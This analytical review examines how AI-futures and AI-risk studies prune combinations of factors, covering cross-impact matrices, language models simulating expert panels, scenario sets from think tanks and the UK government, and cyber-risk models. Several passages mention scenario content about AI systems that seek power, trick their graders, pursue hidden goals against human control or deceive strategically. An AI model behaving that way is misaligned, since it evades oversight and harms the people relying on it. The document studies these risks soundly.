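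Analysts can therefore learn a lot from the size of the leads, which the software has already calculated. Whether a scenario counts as consistent is close to a coin toss when it passes or fails by only 1 or 2 points. Ross and colleagues calculate a related quantity, the "perturbation budget", which is the effort needed to push the system from one consistent scenario to another. The effort can be greater in one direction than in the other, and it depends on how much time is available. But the calculation assumes that the matrix is correct, so it measures how stable the modelled system is, not the effect of a mistaken judgement.

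### What a full matrix costs

With n factors of s states each, a cross-impact matrix needs n(n − 1)s² directed judgements. The hours in the table are calculated at 108 judgements an hour, the pace of participants in the climate workshop.

| Factors, with three states each | Directed judgements | Hours for one expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 180 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 378 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 810 | 7.5 |
| 15 | 1,890 | 17.5 |
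| 20 | 3,420 | 31.7 |

Five experts who each filled in the matrix for 15 factors would need about 88 hours in total, not counting time to explain or discuss their scores. Adding a sixteenth factor would require another 270 judgements from each of them. Experts may be unwilling to complete even a much smaller matrix. Of the 31 people who qualified for the renewable energy survey, only 14 finished it, although its matrix had just 168 cells. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the time, complexity and mental effort put the others off.

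Projects respond by cutting factors. Thompson and colleagues cite separate recommendations to use five, seven, and nine to fifteen factors. They began with 36 factors found in 81 published articles, which gives 1,260 possible directed links even before anyone divides the factors into states. To avoid asking experts about so many links, they took the strength of each one from the articles, calculated how strongly each factor influences the others and is influenced by them, and kept seven factors.

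The 29 factors that Thompson and colleagues dropped include government policy, financial support, and geography and environment. Perceived risk narrowly missed both thresholds for staying in. The articles reported links between survey answers, which favours factors that surveys often measure, and six of the seven remaining factors concern what people know, think or feel about the technology. Thompson and colleagues point out that a missing link may only mean that none of their articles reported it, but the ranking still counted it as zero. A future in which a government withdraws its subsidies is hard to describe with the remaining factors, so pruning the list to save the experts work has probably removed a factor the analysis needs.

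Broll, Blumberg and Weber (2020), in *Constructing Consistent Energy Scenarios using Cross Impact Matrices*, also cut their list of factors before asking for detailed scores. They kept the factors that influence others more than others influence them, and obtained four scenarios for planning electricity networks up to 2050. This rule is a sensible way to find the causes of change, but it would suit a risk study badly. In the AI example, it would keep rivalry, which nothing else in the matrix affects, and could drop incidents, which are the harm that the study is about.

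Broll and colleagues also warn that the results depend partly on the contributors' view of the world, and that limiting this effect requires several contributors. With a fixed number of expert hours, a study can include more factors or collect more opinions per cell. Using a small matrix and a large panel makes the listed combinations more reliable but leaves more scenarios off the list.

One partial remedy is to ask first whether two factors are directly linked, as Ritchey's groups do, and score only the pairs that are. Another is to publish the dropped factors and, after the calculation, check whether any of them would change each surviving scenario.

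### One language model as five experts

Language models can produce scores with very little effort, which would remove the reason for cutting factors. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, an April 2026 paper by Andrew Ross and Alan Ross that has not been peer reviewed, describes a trial of this on Germany's energy transition. One model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, played five experts, on policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the European context. Its instructions were to argue, note dissent and then settle on one answer for each item. The simulated panel chose 15 factors with three states each and filled in the matrix of 1,890 scores. The transcripts of this workshop and two later ones total more than 250,000 words.

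The panel also gave each score a confidence code from 1 to 5, which the researchers converted into a margin of error. The standard deviation was 0.2 for scores with the highest confidence and 1.5 for those with the lowest. The margins grew by half between 2025 and 2050. The researchers added a further random error, with a standard deviation of 0.3, to allow for the possibility that the world differs from the matrix. They then drew new matrices from these ranges and ran the system forward 10,000 times.

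Over the runs, a growing share of pathways became compatible with net-zero emissions by 2050. Another simulated panel, of ten stakeholders, chose one of these pathways, in which hydrogen plays a limited role and climate policy tightens late. Ross and Ross define a scenario's robustness as the share of runs in which it remains consistent, but they give no value for it. The paper therefore shows that the procedure runs from start to finish, but not how many of the scenarios would remain consistent if the matrix contained errors.

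Even a high robustness figure would have been hard to interpret. The same model supplied the scores, the confidence codes and the size of the further error, so its own outputs determined how severely its judgements were tested. The random errors also vary around the panel's scores, so any mistaken assumption in the model that skews many cells in the same direction will affect all 10,000 runs.

A risk analyst would worry more about how pathways were chosen from the results. The stakeholder panel's instructions favoured pathways that reach net zero, and the panel had to justify an exception to choose one with high emissions. An earlier screening removed pathways that slid back after improving or that jumped abruptly without a credible story. These rules are reasonable for producing inputs to an energy model, but in a study of AI risk they would remove many of the scenarios the study is meant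 to find.

Ross and Ross did not compare the matrix with one filled in by human experts, or test whether the five simulated experts were independent. They mention that different models could play the different experts, but they did not try it.

### Why independence matters

A panel is useful because its members make different mistakes. Suppose five judges vote on whether to bar each of the 945 pairs in a box of 15 factors with three states. All the pairs are in fact possible, and each judge wrongly bars one in ten at random. If the judges err independently, the majority bars about 8 pairs, and on average about 40 per cent of the 14.3 million scenarios survive. If all five always make the same mistakes, the majority bars about 95 pairs, and on average only about 225 scenarios survive. The judges agree perfectly in the second case, so the size of a panel and the agreement among its members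 are not enough to show that its pruning can be trusted.

The evidence on whether different models are independent is mixed. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, gave the same verdict in 82 per cent of comparisons, nearly twice the rate for two humans. Each agreed with the humans only about 64 or 65 per cent of the time, so part of the agreement between the models may reflect tendencies they share. In the security survey in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, by contrast, different models agreed little with each other and, in most cases, not at all with the human experts. Individual models also changed their answers between runs. The tasks were too different for either result to carry over to a cross-impact matrix, but a project using a panel of models can measure how often they agree with each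 other and with humans on its own questions.

### How close models come to experts

Models compare more favourably with human experts when the experts are considered as a group. In the study with 16 experts, a model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.715 with the experts' average. This isn't directly comparable with the correlation of 0.158 between individual experts, because averaging removes much of the noise. By the usual formula for averaged ratings, a typical expert would correlate at about 0.34 with the average of the others, which is about half the model's figure.

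*Scalable Delphi* (2026) compared simulated expert panels with human panels that had answered the same questions about cyber risk. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human panel by 5.0 percentage points on average, less than the two human panels differed from each other. The largest gap was on a task to which the models gave a probability of 51 to 61 per cent and the humans 30 to 39. The human experts had objected that the recorded solving time exaggerated the task's difficulty, and the paper suggests that this may explain the models' higher estimates. People who know a field can notice when a question rests on bad data, which is useful when filling in a matrix because one badly defined state affects dozens of cells.

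Models can also be consistently biased. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models rated cybersecurity risks 1.66 points lower than human experts on average. Such a bias makes no difference in a cross-impact matrix if it adds the same amount to every score, as Weimer-Jehle's proof shows. But a pairwise check has a cut-off between "possible" and "barred", so a judge who underrates dangers will bar more of the dangerous pairs.

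None of these comparisons used a cross-impact matrix, so it is unknown how closely a model would agree with experts on one. At the workshop pace, an expert can score 108 randomly chosen cells in an hour, which is enough to estimate the rate of agreement with a model to within about 9 percentage points. If two or three experts scored the same cells, their scores would also show how often experts agree with each other, which is the standard a model should have to meet.

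## AI futures studies that crossed their factors

Only a few projects have crossed factors to describe how AI as a whole might develop. Researchers at the US National Intelligence University did so in 2022, the British government in 2023 and 2026, and a European think tank in 2025. They started with between 32 and 15 million combinations, and each ended with four or five scenarios. They published enough of their working for an outsider to retrace most of the cuts. None reports giving the same question to a free-form group.

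### Fifteen million combinations and one survey

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) divides the future of advanced AI into 14 factors, each with three or four possible states. Six factors concern the technology, such as how capable it becomes, how suddenly it improves and how widely it spreads. Three concern the competition around it and which dangers dominate. Five concern control, including who builds the first advanced system and how strong international governance is.

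An earlier version had 13 factors and 43 states, which makes about 5 million combinations if four factors have four states and nine have three. One more factor with three states brought the total to 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544. (Kilian and colleagues give the number of states as 47, but their results table and this product both contain 46.)

They recruited respondents from universities, AI companies, risk research groups and online forums, and asked them to rate each state separately for its likelihood and its impact on society and security. They received 79 sets of likelihood ratings and 42 of impact ratings, and respondents told them that impact was harder to judge. Some of the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

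| State | Impact | Likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast takeoff (human-level AI becomes superintelligent within days) | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| AI arms race between countries | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| AI systems that seek power and resources | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Advanced AI arrives in 20 to 40 years | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| AI stays about as capable as in 2022 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Close international cooperation | 0.13 | 0.37 |

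The likelihood ratings aren't probabilities. The three possible arrival times (under 20 years, 20 to 40, and over 40) received 0.42, 0.66 and 0.43, which add up to 1.51. The periods overlap slightly, but not enough to explain that total.

To reduce the number of combinations, Kilian and colleagues worked with pairs of states instead of whole scenarios. They report 1,120 pairs after removing redundant and inconsistent ones, but 46 states form only 981 pairs across different factors. They probably included three superintelligence scenarios that their appendix defines. Counting these as a fifteenth factor would give 1,119 pairs, one fewer than they report. In that case, the consistency check removed hardly anything except pairs of states from the same factor.

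The researchers then gave each pair an impact and a likelihood by averaging the ratings of its two states. For example, the pair of human-level AI (impact 0.74, likelihood 0.51) and a competitive takeoff (0.50 and 0.55) received an impact of about 0.6 and a likelihood of 0.53. An algorithm sorted pairs with similar scores into four groups, and the researchers matched the states to the groups and wrote one future for each group.

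Averaging is a poor substitute for a consistency check. AI can't both stay at its 2022 level and take off fast, yet averaging gives the pair a likelihood of 0.36. That is higher than the 0.27 for unchanged AI alone, although a combination can't be more likely than either of its parts. The averages also add no information about how states interact, because they are calculated only from ratings of single states. Most of the 15 million combinations therefore did not affect the result.

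Grouping by score also tends to put the worst states together. *Emergence*, the most dangerous of the four futures, contains the highest-impact state of at least eight factors, including a fast takeoff, an arms race, centralised development and arrival within 20 years. A fast takeoff during close international cooperation has an average impact of about 0.5, so the method rates it as moderate. Crossing factors should bring mixed scenarios like this to people's attention.

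In *Accelerating Change*, one of the other futures, technology monopolies grow stronger than governments, but safety standards and international governance improve. Kilian and colleagues see such unusual combinations as a benefit of the method, and this one is worth discussing. However, it came from similar scores, and nobody judged whether its parts fit together.

The researchers also calculated correlations between the ratings and took them as a sign that a change in one state could influence another. The survey can't establish this, because it recorded opinions about each state separately. Respondents considered it unlikely that AI would stay at its 2022 level, and they were right. AI has already passed the low capability assumed in *Balancing Act*, the mildest of the four futures.

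### Nine factors from 25 candidates

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, used a much smaller morphological box and explained how it pruned the box. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting scenarios year by year. The team worked on them from August 2024 to April 2025 and chose morphological analysis partly because Norway had used it in security planning.

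The team began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI, although its published lists contain only 22. It kept nine that seemed causally independent and turned each into a yes/no question.

| Factor | What "yes" means |
| --- | --- |
| Useful agents | AI reliably does tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average-paying jobs |
| Automated AI research | AI can speed up the whole process of AI research and development at least threefold |
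| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse |
| Scalable alignment | A known method keeps AI to its developer's goals even when people can no longer judge its work |
| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
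| Powerful open weights | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations |
| Arms race | The US and Chinese governments have both launched large projects to win a decisive advantage through AI |
| Safety treaty | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, bindingly restrict the most powerful models |

Choosing the factors cut the space far more than any later step. Twenty-five yes/no factors have 33.6 million combinations and nine have 512, so the team discarded all but one in every 65,536 combinations before it looked at any scenarios. It had to drop most of the factors, but its choice of which ones to drop determined which scenarios the box could represent.

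The team dropped factors that it considered causes or results of the nine it kept. For example, it removed security at AI companies because poor security mostly affects whether open models exist and who is ahead. That reasoning treats a stolen model like a published one. None of the nine factors covers a model that only one criminal group has obtained, which is a serious omission for a study of misuse.

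The team brought back some dropped factors when it wrote the stories. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan occurs in the ending called *Hot War*, and *Plateau* includes an economic downturn and a shortage of training data. But the writers added each factor only to the story where they thought of it, and did not work out what an invasion of Taiwan would mean in a world with a safety treaty or widely available open models.

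### The four exclusions

The team then looked at small groups of factors and removed scenarios that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. The table gives the four exclusions it published, as printed, with the number of scenarios each removes by itself and the number that would remain if the team had applied only the other three.

| Excluded combination | Removes by itself | Left without this exclusion |
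| --- | --- | --- |
| No scalable alignment, no automated AI research | 128 | 252 |
| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead, no treaty | 64 | 240 |
| Powerful open weights, no effective guardrails | 128 | 280 |
| Arms race, no automated AI research | 128 | 252 |

Together, the exclusions leave 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210 of the 512 scenarios. The two exclusions about automated research leave 5 of the 8 combinations of alignment, research and arms race. The exclusion about front-runners leaves 7 of 8 combinations, and the one about open weights leaves 3 of 4. The factor for useful agents keeps both its states.

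The team made the alignment exclusion because misaligned AI is less dangerous if AI can't speed up its own development. That would justify ignoring the alignment factor in scenarios without automated research, but the exclusion instead deletes the ones in which nobody has solved alignment. In all those that remain, developers have a reliable method for aligning systems more capable than people can supervise.

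This rules out the state of the world in April 2025, when the team finished its work. AI couldn't speed up the whole research process threefold then, and nobody had a proven method of scalable alignment. The published stories don't seem to follow the exclusion either. In *Plateau*, progress stalls and AI systems learn to trick the software that grades them, and the story mentions no breakthrough in alignment.

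The exclusion also discards a plausible danger, because a misaligned system could do serious harm without being able to do AI research. In *Open Frontier*, a scenario from the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), progress slows and AI only partly automates its own development, yet rogue systems still cause serious trouble.

The exclusion about front-runners is mistaken. The team assumed that a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead can't both exist without a treaty. This is true if the front-runner is American, because it would by definition be at least a year ahead of China. But if the front-runner is Chinese, the best American developer is behind and therefore less than a year ahead, so both answers are "yes".

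The four combinations of these two factors describe four different worlds:

- an American front-runner
- a front-runner from another country
- several American developers well ahead of China
- a close race

The exclusion removes every no-treaty scenario in which China leads. The team's explanation is also confusing, because it describes a narrow lead as the United States being *at least* a year ahead, the opposite of its own definition. Developments since April 2025 make the omission look worse. The Government Office for Science reports that China has become the leader in open-weight systems and that America's lead is now contested. It also considers the possibility that China overtakes the United States if progress slows.

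The team excluded the combination of powerful open-weights models and no large-scale misuse "not because it is unlikely", but because scenarios with misuse were more relevant to policy and it wanted a manageable number. As printed, however, the code excludes open models whose guardrails fail. That would delete *Decentralised Mayhem*, an ending in which a research group breaks the safeguards on an open model and hackers use the uncensored versions for a wave of attacks. The team presumably meant to exclude open models with effective guardrails. Both versions remove one of four combinations, so the total is 210 either way.

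Even the corrected code would not match the description. The guardrails factor covers closed models and biological design tools, so it doesn't record whether criminals misuse a model they have downloaded. The box has no factor for whether large-scale misuse occurs.

Relevance is a weak reason for this exclusion in a study meant to test policies. A government considering a ban on powerful open models needs to see a future where the ban prevents a disaster and one where it gives up useful technology for little gain. Özcan and colleagues partly make up for this with *A Bright Winter*, in which open models keep AI cheap, large organisations withstand a rise in cybercrime and nobody uses AI to create a new bioweapon. But progress has stalled in that ending, so its open models may not be powerful by the team's definition.

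The excluded combination may already have occurred in the real world. The team counted misuse as large-scale if it caused more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, or changed election results by more than 3 per cent. No publicly known AI-enabled attack has come near the first two thresholds, and the effect on elections is hard to measure. Whether the combination has occurred therefore depends mainly on whether any open model now available took more than 10²⁷ operations to train.

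The arms race exclusion assumes that governments won't make AI a top security priority until AI can greatly speed up its own development. But governments can start a race because they expect a breakthrough. Özcan and colleagues themselves describe an arms race narrative that "dominated early 2025", before any such breakthrough. The Government Office for Science does not follow the exclusion, since *Open Frontier* combines slow progress with weak international cooperation and a conflict that disrupts the supply of chips.

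Later events do not clearly refute the arms race exclusion. The Government Office for Science describes a shift in American policy from safety towards growth and global leadership, but the team's definition also requires both governments to run large projects aimed at a decisive advantage. The evidence on capability makes the exclusion less restrictive. By February 2026, leading models could complete software tasks of about 12 hours roughly half the time. If AI soon triples the speed of AI research, the team's rule will allow an arms race.

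### From 210 scenarios to ten endings

The four exclusions reduced the number of scenarios by a factor of 2.4. The team then reduced the rest by a factor of 21, grouping them into about ten narratives by discussing which worlds were similar and which were essential, without a distance measure or algorithm. The team writes in one place that it did not aim for a fixed number of narratives and in another that it set a maximum of ten.

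The grouping is hard to check. The team's example is a world in which AI research is automated, the United States is only slightly ahead of China and there is no treaty. Of the 210 scenarios, 24 fit this description. They are split evenly between scenarios with and without scalable alignment, although the team calls misaligned advanced AI "an existentially dangerous event". The team considered whether such differences changed the story enough to justify a separate scenario, but did not publish its answer for each one. The methodology page also has an ellipsis in place of the example's values for the nine factors.

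The team had time to be more thorough. At a minute each, reading all 210 scenarios would take three and a half hours, and reading all 512 about eight and a half, a small part of an eight-month project. The exclusions therefore saved little reading. Ten well-chosen scenarios could also have covered most or all of the permitted pairs of states, and a table of their values would have let readers check the coverage.

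The final set doesn't match the ten initial narratives because the team revised them after consulting 20 experts from outside the AI industry. The team had first assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict. Some experts thought a long standoff between rival powers was also possible, so the arms race scenario now has one ending of each kind. None of the nine factors distinguishes a war from a standoff, so the consultation revealed a missing factor.

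The other reported addition was a combination the scenarios had missed. After Chinese developers released strong open models, the team added an ending to its *Take-off* scenario in which many developers in different countries stay close to the frontier. The box could already describe automated research without a clear front-runner, and none of the exclusions removed it, so the possibility was apparently lost when the team grouped the combinations.

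The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios (*Plateau*, *Big AI*, *Diplomacy*, *Arms Race* and *Take-off*), each with two endings. The team sorts them by how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is. This is a little odd, because the team chose morphological analysis to go beyond two-axis frameworks. The two axes are easier for readers to remember than nine factors, but they hide the combinations that made the method worth using. A well-informed group could probably have reached the same five headings by discussion. The team also decided not to estimate how likely the scenarios are, so an analyst can't use them directly in a risk calculation.

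### The British government's scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) presents scenarios that officials prepared quickly in 2023 for the AI Safety Summit. They collected 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five factors: the capability of AI, access to it, its safety, how much people use it, and global cooperation. They gave each factor two extreme states, which produced 32 combinations. They then compared every extreme with every other and eliminated the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, leaving 13. Experts voted to help choose five diverse and interesting scenarios from these.

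Five yes/no factors have 40 pairs of states but only 32 combinations, so checking the pairs is more work than reading the scenarios. Excluding four pairs is enough to cut the 32 combinations to 13 if those pairs link the five factors in a chain. The methodology chapter doesn't list the pairs that the officials ruled out or the 19 scenarios this removed, so readers can't examine these judgements as closely as those of the Centre for Future Generations.

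The officials did publish a score from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for each finished scenario:

| Factor | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disappoints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Open access | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

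If scores of 4 and 5 count as high and scores of 1 and 2 as low, the five scenarios contain 24 of the 40 possible pairs of extreme scores. Eight of the 16 missing pairs involve high global cooperation, because cooperation never scores above 3. This omission was partly deliberate. The officials left out largely favourable scenarios because they wanted to challenge policymakers, and because most of the experts they consulted thought a good outcome would require government action, which the scenarios exclude.

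The pattern for access and safety is harder to justify. Both scenarios with open access have unsafe AI, and all three with controlled access have fairly safe AI. No scenario includes safe open models or a large company keeping a dangerous system to itself. A policymaker might therefore conclude that restricting access is enough to make AI safe. The open-weights exclusion in the Centre for Future Generations study has a similar effect, and both studies build into their scenarios an assumption about openness that experts dispute.

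The officials kept the same method when they updated the scenarios in June 2026. They made job losses a separate factor, because the earlier set had combined how widely people use AI with its effect on employment. Six factors give 64 combinations if each is set to one of its two extremes, or 15,625 if each can take any score from 1 to 5. The new methodology chapter gives the number of scenarios at each stage only for the 2023 exercise.

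The new set fills two of the gaps. In *Take-Off*, the United States controls access to the strongest systems, which pursue hidden goals against human control. In *Augmented Growth*, which the officials added for balance, international cooperation is strong and AI is reasonably secure.

It also leaves out the earlier set's combination of the highest capability with low use, *Unpredictable Advanced AI*. The 2026 scenarios generally assume that people adopt AI more as it improves, but the Government Office for Science acknowledges that laws, costs or public attitudes could keep adoption of very capable AI low, and that job losses might then be smaller. It also thinks public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, but the scenarios don't treat trust as a separate factor.

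The scales also exclude some futures. The lowest score for adoption still means that individuals and businesses use AI regularly, and the lowest score for capability means AI substantially better than in 2026. The officials based these limits on what they considered plausible by 2030. They may be right, but the six scales can't represent a future in which a disaster or public backlash makes people largely abandon AI. The Centre for Future Generations also left public backlash out of its box, because it treated backlash as a cause of other developments.

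## Choosing combinations in AI risk models

Futures studies can stop at a few stories, but a risk model has to attach a probability and an amount of harm to each scenario. Most such models cover one AI system or one type of harm, so they use narrower factors, such as who acts, with what ability, by what route and against what target. These give far fewer combinations than the 15 million in the 2022 study of AI futures, but each one takes much more work. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) write in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that a single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. At that rate, the 560 combinations in their cybersecurity example would take almost 47 years.

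Two frameworks from 2025 handle the effort of modelling combinations differently. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) go through a long list of a system's features and estimate each risk roughly, because they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Murray and colleagues model a few combinations in detail. They describe the broader approach as systematic but potentially overwhelming, and acknowledge that theirs gives up some breadth for depth.

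### Scanning a system one aspect at a time

Wisakanto and colleagues divide the features of an AI system and its surroundings into four categories. Capabilities are what the system can do, and domain knowledge is the information it has about high-risk subjects. Affordances are the access, tools and resources that let it act, and impact domains are the parts of people's lives, society and nature that it could harm. Each category contains groups of individual "aspects". Before they start, assessors choose a protocol, working through the groups in the lighter protocols and the aspects in the more thorough ones.

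| Category | Groups | Named aspects | Example of an aspect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities | 5 | 32 | situational awareness |
| Domain knowledge | 1 | 5 | life and environmental sciences |
| Affordances | 1 | 6 | access control |
| Impact domains | 3 | 18 | social cohesion and cultural norms |
| Total | 10 | 61 | |

The choice of level therefore changes the scan's length about sixfold. The framework's workbook has a table of example harms for each group, at six levels of severity from marginal to globally catastrophic. For the seven groups in the first three categories, the table gives separate examples of harm from competence (the system succeeds at something dangerous) and from incompetence (it fails at something important). That makes 7 × 2 × 6 + 3 × 6 = 102 cells for the ten groups. A table for individual aspects would have 624.

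This resembles a morphological box, in which choosing one aspect from each category would give 32 × 5 × 6 × 18 = 17,280 combinations. The assessors use bottleneck analysis instead. They take each aspect in turn, hold the others fixed, and ask what harm would become possible if that aspect reached the highest level plausible for the system. For a reasoning ability, they might ask at what level it would allow strategic deception. They then trace the steps from the aspect to the harm, or work backwards from a harm to the aspects it requires.

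Changing one aspect at a time makes sense for a particular system, because most of its features are already known. If a system has expert knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a network, raising only its planning ability will show the danger of combining all three. This method covers every scenario one step from the present system, but it can miss scenarios two steps away, such as a developer's next release having both better planning and new access to tools.

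The more thorough protocols also check how pairs of aspects interact. Ten groups form 45 pairs, which is manageable, but 61 aspects form 1,830. For combinations of three or more aspects, Wisakanto and colleagues rely on catalogues of known threats and on the assessors' own ideas. Their example of a serious interaction combines logical reasoning, detailed cybersecurity knowledge and privileged access, and they say that no two of these would be enough for the sophisticated attack planning it describes. An assessor who checked every pair could therefore still miss this interaction.

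A covering array would greatly reduce the number of scenarios. If each of the 61 aspects is either "ordinary" or "raised", ten scenarios are enough to include every combination of states for any two aspects. But nine of those scenarios would have an average of about 34 raised aspects each, and nobody could tell which of them caused the harm. The slower scan produces results that assessors can explain. A sensible compromise would be to raise two aspects together only where one plausibly strengthens the other, and to record the pairs that nobody examined.

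Assessors visit every aspect but don't consider every harm connected with it. They choose which pathways to develop based on how severe they expect the harm to be, guided by the literature and "prominent threat models". They also decide when they have sampled an aspect enough and record why. This is more structured than a free-form session because it makes assessors consider subjects, such as ecosystems or collective decision-making, that a group might otherwise neglect in favor of hacking. But what they find under each heading still depends on what comes to mind. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the predefined categories and examples may anchor assessors and discourage unusual ideas, which is a reasonable worry given the fault-tree experiments.

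The most elaborate protocols also apply a list of 26 ways in which a risk can spread or grow, such as small harms accumulating or many users making the same mistake at once. Applying the full list to one scenario per aspect would produce 1,586 variants to consider.

The final report shows the highest risk level found in each group and in the whole assessment. Reporting the maximum keeps the worst pathway visible, whereas an average would dilute it, and overlooking a moderate risk won't change the overall level. However, ten separate scenarios at one level look the same as a single scenario at that level, and the overall level is wrong if the assessors missed the worst scenario.

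The workbook was still an early version in user testing when the paper appeared. Experts who reviewed the framework liked how it breaks down complex scenarios and asked for exercises to calibrate assessors. Wisakanto and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether the scan finds more hazards than a discussion would and whether two teams would find the same ones.

### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

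The method of Murray and colleagues starts with every combination of three factors. The actor comes from a five-level scale running from hobbyist hackers to the most capable states, the target from official lists of critical sectors, and the "vector", or type of attack, from a study of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. With 5 actor levels, 16 sectors on the American list and 7 types of attack, there are 560 combinations.

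They then prune in two rounds. In the first, they favour historically common combinations, include a few novel features for variety, and remove implausible combinations. In the second, they look for combinations that capture the ways AI could help an attacker, which are improving the quality of attacks, increasing their number, and making new kinds of attack possible.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method and kept nine scenarios. The team first merged the sectors into four groups and redefined the attacks with the help of experts, because a label such as "phishing" describes only one step of an attack. The nine scenarios are therefore not a subset of the original 560. The published selection rules keep the general method's criteria of historical prevalence, realism and expected help from AI, but they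 add the removal of near-duplicates and have no rule favouring novelty.

The table shows how many of the nine scenarios combine each level of actor with each group of targets.

| Actor | Businesses with money or data | Government and defence | Energy, water and industry | Transport and emergency services |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 1 (amateurs) | 1 | – | – | – |
| Level 2 | 2 | – | – | – |
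| Level 3 | 3 | – | – | – |
| Level 4 | – | – | 2 | – |
| Level 5 (leading states) | – | 1 | – | – |

Only 5 of the 20 cells contain a scenario, and each level of actor appears with a single group of targets, which makes the results harder to interpret. Murray and colleagues found no strong relationship between an attacker's skill and the amount AI helped, and suggested that differences in targets and types of attack might be one reason. Levels 1 to 3 all attack businesses, but with different types of attack, so the team can't separate the effect of skill from that of the attack type. Giving attackers of different skill the same type of attack and the same targets would have let the team check whether those differences explained the result.

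The team also used four of its limited number of scenarios to examine whether AI helps attackers move on to larger victims. They form two pairs that can be compared directly, because the scenarios in each pair differ only in the size of the target. This is a good use of them, but it also shows that three factors were too few. The team had left out the target's defences, reasoning that they follow from the type of target, but then had to bring them back in the form of size to describe its own scenarios.

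The rule about realism is the most questionable. Murray and colleagues removed amateurs attacking critical infrastructure, for example, because amateurs generally can't do it. That is a judgement about a world without AI, but the model is meant to show how AI changes what attackers can do. The model partly guards against this problem because it defines actors by the most advanced operation they would carry out. An amateur who could disrupt a power company with AI's help would count as an additional actor at a higher level, and experts estimate the number of actors. But this works only if the experts remember to include people who could not have attempted such an attack before.

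How much AI will help is also hard to judge in advance. When the team estimated the effect of the AI systems then available, estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in two. The fall was partly an artefact, because the language models that supplied these estimates tended to give narrower ranges than the original estimates. Still, not all the scenarios behaved as the team had expected when it chose them. If the team had dropped a combination that AI would have made much more dangerous, the results would not show the mistake.

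Four cybersecurity experts helped the team refine the list over several rounds, which gives some protection against missing scenarios. The methodology paper reports a small test of expert review in which Murray and colleagues falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities they sent to a reviewer, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, and spotting a wrong number is a different skill from noticing that a scenario is missing. The team could test the second skill by deleting a scenario from the list and seeing whether a new reviewer asks for it.

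Language models could also make a cheap first pass over all the combinations before anyone prunes them. In the cyber project, nine human experts estimated one scenario, and language models simulating experts estimated the whole set. The models tended to predict less total risk than the humans, and the gap widened for more advanced capabilities. They might therefore rank scenarios that depend on very capable AI too low, so a human should at least read the lowest-ranked ones.

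### Harms with no history

Murray and colleagues accept that their selection favours historically common scenarios. Experts had suggested unprecedented scenarios in which an AI agent is the attacker, autonomous vehicles are the target, or AI worms are the means. Murray and colleagues reply that these probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months.

The selection rules are only part of the reason these scenarios are absent. The scale of actors runs from hobbyists to states and has no entry for an AI agent acting by itself, and the types of attack come from a record of what people have already tried. No combination therefore includes an attack by an autonomous AI agent, and even a strong preference for novelty could not have selected one. The team would have to add AI agents to the actor scale before crossing the factors. Adding one actor, one target and one type of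 attack would increase the number of combinations from 560 to 6 × 17 × 8 = 816, of which 256 would include at least one new entry.

The reply also depends on novel scenarios being a small part of the *risk*, and their low probability doesn't establish that. Suppose one type of attack happens every year and costs $10 billion, while another happens once a century and costs $1 trillion. Both have an expected cost of $10 billion a year. But the rare one probably won't have happened in the past 20 years, so a rule based on past incidents will usually keep only the first.

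Murray and colleagues chose scenarios for a 12-month horizon, but they also use the models to estimate the risk from a future AI system that can solve every task in two cybersecurity benchmarks. This approach assumes that better AI would make attackers more successful at familiar crimes, but the largest changes might be in the scenarios they left out.

Past incidents are a good starting point because they supply the baseline, the risk without AI, to which the team compares everything else. Predictions about common attacks are also easier to check, since security companies would notice a sharp rise in extortion. A list of familiar attacks is probably the right one for a company deciding how to spend next year's security budget.

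The rule would work badly in other fields, though, and Murray and colleagues hope to apply the method to biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. They note that there have been no biological attacks in recent years, which limits how high the baseline can be, and that loss of control has no baseline in the ordinary sense. A team that kept only scenarios with recorded incidents would have little left to model in either field. They also say that their estimates probably understate total harm when a few extreme events cause most of it, and recommend modelling those events separately.

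Modellers could reserve a few places in the set for combinations with no precedent, and calculate an upper bound for them instead of a best estimate. The bounding method that Salo and colleagues used for the nuclear waste repository doesn't need a record of past accidents, but it does need defensible limits on the probabilities. A wide bound may be the most that anyone can justify.

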